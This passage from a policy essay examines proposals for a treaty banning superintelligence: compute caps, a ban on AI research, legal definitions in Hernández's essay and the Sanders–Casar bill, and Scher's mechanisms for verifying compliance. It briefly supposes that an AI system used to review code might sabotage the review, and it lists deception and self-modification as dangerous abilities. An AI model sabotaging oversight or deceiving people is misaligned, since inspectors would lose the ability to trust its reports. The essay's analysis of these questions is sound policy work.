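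Military force is a less reliable backstop than the proposal suggests. The 2025 strikes on Iran's enrichment plants also ended inspections there. An attack on a data center could similarly destroy the chips that inspectors knew about and give the government a strong reason to hide the rest. And neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centers without risking nuclear war. Between them, the treaty would depend on each believing that superintelligence would leave it worse off, whoever built it.

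### Would governments sign it?

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Barnett wrote in 2026 that world leaders were still unlikely to accept the necessary inspections. He expects the obstacles to grow as AI companies become richer and lobby harder, and as businesses, armies and ordinary users come to depend on their products. A war between the United States and China would make even negotiations impossible.

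American policy in 2026 showed little sign of support for such a treaty. Some legislators wanted to ban superintelligence, but the Trump administration's chip controls restricted other countries without committing the United States to the same limits. At the biological weapons talks, the administration's delegates had questioned even the mention of legally binding verification. Neither position was a decision about an AI treaty, but a government that resists laboratory inspections would be unlikely to support placing permanent foreign inspectors in its data centers.

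The draft responds that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, and would then enforce the treaty as well. Much of the draft depends on this assumption, which explains why rivals would admit inspectors, why other countries would join and why members would risk a war to stop a violator. If leaders became only moderately worried, they might sign a treaty and then ignore breaches that were hard to punish.

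For that reason, the early stages of the proposal may be more practical. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path that starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration, secure communication channels and limited exchanges of information about data centers. Later, the two governments would warn each other before large training runs and test verification methods together before accepting any cap. Barnett recommends several steps a country could take alone, such as recording where its chips are, requiring new chips to report their location, and encouraging small customers to rent computing time instead of buying hardware. None of these steps would forbid training. A register of chips would also help enforce existing American export controls, so a government could justify the expense even if it never intended to sign a treaty.

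## Banning AI research

Scher and colleagues want their treaty to restrict research as well as cap training compute, because better methods would gradually undo the cap. They concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

A sudden jump worries them more than steady progress, because inspectors would get little warning. By the estimate they use, the invention of the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. At the usual threefold a year, that is almost two years of progress from one idea:

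3ᵗ = 7.2, so t ≈ 1.8 years

After a similar discovery, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with today's methods. Researchers might also find an approach very different from today's neural networks that needs far less hardware, and limits on chips would then do very little to restrict AI.

Opponents answer that a research ban would forbid thought and publication, and that no government could enforce it. A new method may start as a few equations in a notebook, which are much harder to detect than a training run that fills a building. In the United States, a ban on publishing code would also face the argument that source code is speech, which judges accepted in the encryption cases.

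A ban on AI research would be hard to enforce against a mathematician working at home, but a company with investors, a legal department and thousands of employees would mostly obey it. Most researchers would also have a reason to comply, because they want to publish and be respected by their colleagues. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that a ban would reduce effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. If progress in methods were proportional to effort, a threefold improvement that now takes a year would take at least ten years. Progress would probably slow less than that, since the people who continued might be unusually able or have government support. Still, even a ban that some people evaded could make a compute cap stay effective several times longer.

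### Outcomes and precursors

Campaigners often say they want to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. Katalina Hernández, a corporate lawyer who moved into AI safety, objects in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025) that such a law would apply only after the harm, when nobody would be left to enforce it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as a person.

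Taken literally, her argument goes too far, because laws against drunk driving punish people for creating a danger, whether or not anyone gets hurt. But the danger from AI is harder to prove. A court can measure the alcohol in a driver's blood, but no prosecutor could prove in advance that a particular model might end humanity, and the developer's experts would testify that it couldn't. A legislature needs a measurable limit like the one for blood alcohol, which is more or less what Hernández proposes.

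She wants the law to name measurable abilities that would make a catastrophe possible, such as replicating without human help, acquiring resources on a large scale and deceiving people systematically. A company would be liable once its system had such an ability, regardless of intent. She argues that murder law can tolerate vague wording because a wrong verdict does not end civilization and the threat of prison discourages people from testing the limits. She expects an AGI ban to look more like European product rules, with fines that a company can treat as a business cost. Company lawyers would then treat the ban as they treat tax law, under which she reckons multinationals legally do perhaps 80 percent of what legislators wanted to prevent.

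Her model is nuclear arms control, which uses the figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The comparison is weaker than she suggests, because inspectors use those figures as targets for detecting losses, not as legal limits. Japan lawfully owns more than 40 metric tons of plutonium, and the nuclear treaty bans the weapons without specifying an amount of material. But she is right that inspectors need a quantity they can measure, and nobody has such a quantity for deception.

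Some of Hernández's readers doubted that precision was worth waiting for. One argued that a ban should start out broader than necessary and narrow as scientists learn more, because the industry's lobbyists may grow stronger during the wait. Another cited the American assault-weapons ban, which described the forbidden rifles in detail. Many of those details concerned appearance, and hunting rifles at least as powerful stayed legal. Hernández replied that the detail made the ban usable in law. Both Hernández and the second reader have a point, since a court can apply a precise rule even if it describes the wrong thing.

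Another proposal was to ban all AI systems except those that are verifiably incapable of becoming dangerous, such as a model trained only on protein structures. One objection was that a similar definition of a nuclear weapon would include a glass of tap water. Regulators do take this approach with medicines, barring companies from selling a new drug until they have shown that it is safe and effective. Clinical trials can provide that evidence, but no test can yet establish that a general-purpose model lacks a dangerous ability.

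A lawyer in Tokyo recommended giving the regulator more discretion. In the lawyer's experience, Japan's tax authority publishes answers to companies' questions but does not let anyone exploit a loophole in bad faith. Hernández feared that companies would move their riskiest projects to countries with looser rules. Discretion is also harder to defend when the penalty is prison, because people should be able to know what is a crime before they act.

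A reader commenting on the copy of the essay in Hernández's newsletter proposed specific limits. The proposal would ban training any model with more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or an expected score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. DeepSeek's V3 is well under the parameter and compute limits but scored more than 87 percent on the exam, so the three limits would not ban the same models. Developers can also only estimate a model's exam score before training it.

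### How the 2025 statement and the American bill define superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks." That description works for a petition, but if a law used it as the definition, a company could legally build AI that fell just short of it and was nearly as dangerous.

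The American bill sets a lower threshold, which its sponsors have already changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, included systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. When they unveiled the bill on September 23, 2026, a system had to exceed human performance across "most domains," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The change probably removes some existing models from the definition, but neither version explains which humans to compare a system with or how to count domains.

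The bill also covers any system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, the kind of definition Hernández criticizes, but it bans precursors as well, as she recommends. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these precursors as a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Without a threshold, these are hardly the clear lines she had in mind. Like the trait of automating AI research, the capacity to deceive already exists in current models.

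Hernández predicted that policymakers who lacked a good definition would fall back on compute, and part of the Sanders bill relies on it. The bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department had set rules, and companies would then need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The maximum penalty of 20 years in prison addresses her worry about fines. But the bill has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The British bill, drafted by ControlAI, is a private member's bill, and very few of those become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

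### A training method with two uses

These definitions all describe systems. Someone who discovers a better way to train a model hasn't built a forbidden system, so a research ban needs a definition of its own.

Suppose a hospital's research group finds a way to train neural networks with a quarter of the usual compute. It tests the method by using 10²⁰ FLOP to train a model that reads heart scans. The method would work equally well for a general-purpose language model.

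Neither a ban on superintelligence nor a ban on Hernández's precursors would cover the scan reader, because it can't replicate or deceive anyone. A test of purpose, like the one in the biological weapons treaty, would also allow the group's work. Once the group publishes its paper, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP can achieve what previously took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

To catch this method, the law would have to consider what other people could do with it. For example, the law might forbid any technique that cuts the compute needed for general-purpose models by more than 20 percent. But the hospital would have to try its method on a general-purpose model to find out whether its heart research was legal, and that experiment would be restricted research. A small experiment could also wrongly suggest that the method is legal, because some methods help much more at large scale.

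The draft treaty partly solves the problem by separating banned research from research that people may do under supervision. It also exempts specialized models and keeps a list of approved methods, so the hospital could use its discovery for heart scans while the authorities kept it off the list for general-purpose models. This seems the most workable form of the rule, because it controls the use of a method in a place that inspectors can visit. But once the paper makes the method public, a secret project can use it too, so the authorities would also want to review papers before publication.

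### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher leaves open which research a treaty should prohibit and asks how governments could verify compliance. He considers three kinds of violator. The first is a secret state project with good security and perhaps its own hidden data centers. The second is an established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is highly capable but known to the authorities and generally law-abiding. The third is a rogue academic or small group, possibly ideologically motivated, that would probably make slow progress unless it found an entirely new approach. His 28 verification mechanisms fall into four groups.

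| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organizations that could do restricted research | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, review of papers before publication |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs, monitoring of what users ask models to do |
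| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Security for unpublished algorithms and for models that can do AI research |

For secret projects, Scher puts whistleblowers first. As a precedent for rewarding them, he cites the American financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state laboratory would pay no penalties that could fund rewards, so a treaty would need a separate fund. It would also need to offer asylum to the informant's family, as Scher suggests. Rewards also attract bad tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than half of them. As with the Soviet defectors, the method also depends on the project employing enough people that one of them will talk.

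Interviews can reach researchers who would never come forward on their own. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. The number of people to question is large but manageable. Scher puts the relevant researchers at anywhere from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer, and considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. Two inspectors holding two interviews a day for 200 days a year would see 400 people, so fifty pairs could see 20,000. Getting honest answers is harder. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but if that government is running the secret project, the researcher has reason to keep quiet in front of its official. UN inspectors met this problem in Iraq before the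 2003 war, when many scientists refused to be questioned in private.

Resident auditors would work full-time inside companies that could easily return to restricted research. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. But a reactor has a fixed design and instruments that show what it is doing, while a research project may consist of conversations and a few files. Auditors would need the expertise to recognize a forbidden idea, and most people with that expertise have worked for the audited companies or their competitors. The companies would also worry about trade secrets, particularly if an auditor came from a rival country.

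Automated code review is meant to reduce that worry. An AI system would read all of a company's code and experiment logs and tell inspectors only whether it had found a possible violation. Software companies already use such tools to look for bugs and security flaws. But inspectors would have to be sure that the company had submitted everything, that nobody had tricked the reviewing system, and that the system itself was not sabotaging the review. False alarms would be a burden too. Suppose one of the 10,000 changes a company makes to its code each week is forbidden. A reviewer that catches 99 percent of forbidden changes and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent ones would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case.

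Inspectors could also review the code for every permitted training run on monitored chips and look for unfamiliar methods. This would catch a secret group that developed an idea on a few hidden chips and then tried to use it on a big legal cluster. It can't detect a method developed and used only on hidden chips, but it covers the largest data centers, where a better method would do the most harm, and it doesn't require anyone to watch what researchers read or think. Such a review has no close precedent. The nearest is perhaps the American drug regulator's review of clinical trials before they start, which Scher cites for the related idea of registering research plans in advance.

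### How much hardware does an idea need?

Much research needs so little hardware that no search for chips would find it. In a 2025 study that Scher cites, Barnett examined the innovations in method behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. About half of them had taken less than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. At the working rate used throughout, eight H100s would finish that amount in under four days:

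10²¹ ÷ (8 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 310,000 seconds ≈ 3.6 days

Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight chips, which is half the number the draft treaty would let anyone own without inspection.

The finding counts every innovation equally, and the other half needed more hardware. People who train large models also report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones. Scher cites a 2025 interview with Google's Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer on this point, and work by Gundlach's team on methods whose benefits depend on scale. A secret group with 16 H100s could test a hundred ideas at 10²¹ FLOP each in about six months. But if it needed a run of 10²⁴ FLOP to find out which ones mattered, that run would take five years on the same chips.

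Small experiments are therefore nearly impossible to police, but they may not be enough to advance frontier AI. Scher notes that researchers disagree about how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research, and the companies that could settle the question have not published enough to do so.

### When AI systems do the research

Enforcement through whistleblowers, interviews and auditors relies on people doing the research. AI companies are trying to automate that research, and Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of it, perhaps all, by the time any treaty takes effect. A secret project might then need only chips, a capable model and a handful of loyal staff.

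Automating research would also make some monitoring easier to accept, because reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading a scientist's private notes. Operators of monitored data centers could screen models' work for forbidden research, much as AI companies already screen for other misuse. But a user might disguise the work, and the screening would cover only monitored chips. Running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to find nearly every chip.

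A treaty could instead try to keep models from becoming good at AI research. Scher mentions the idea of limiting computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and requiring a low score on tests of research ability. The limit on code is looser than it sounds, because 5 percent of the 5.5 trillion tokens that a model under the treaty's cap could use is 275 billion, nearly as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A low test score would be weak evidence that a model can't do research, because it may have abilities that the testers failed to bring out.

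Timing matters more for the research ban than for any other part of the proposal. If a treaty takes effect before models can do AI research well, a violator needs both experts and chips. If it takes effect later, a violator who already has the weights of such a model needs only chips.

### Born secret

The US Atomic Energy Act classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons by default, without an official having to examine it first. The rule applies even to someone who works the information out alone, without access to government documents. Lawyers call such information "born secret." Scher cites the rule as a precedent for restricting AI methods, along with a 1951 law that lets the government block the publication of patent applications that could harm national security.

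The best-known test of the born-secret rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and tours of government plants. He wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling public debate about the weapons. When *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to print his article, the government sued.

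Judge Robert Warren stopped publication in March. He accepted that a mistaken order would seriously damage free speech, but wrote that a mistake in the other direction "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule was constitutional.

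Warren's order is somewhat encouraging for advocates of a research ban, because he was willing to forbid publication when the possible harm was great enough. But the order lasted only six months, and it failed because someone else had reached the same result. A similar failure would matter more with AI, because Morland's readers still had no bomb material, while a developer can immediately use a better training method on chips it already owns.

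Governments can also informally ask researchers to keep ideas secret. One of Hernández's readers recalls a physics student who described an idea to nuclear security experts and was asked never to mention it again. The story is secondhand, but it is consistent with the NSA's efforts in the 1970s to have encryption papers submitted for voluntary review. Such requests work best in a small field whose members see the danger. AI research is a large field whose members disagree about the danger, and its methods are often short enough to explain in conversation. Scher accepts that keeping today's unpublished methods secret would delay violators only at first.

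Compulsory review would be a very large task. NeurIPS, a single AI conference, received more than 20,000 papers in 2025. Scher would limit review before publication to high-risk organizations and researchers. That would make the task manageable, but the reviewers would probably never see a heart-scan paper from a hospital.
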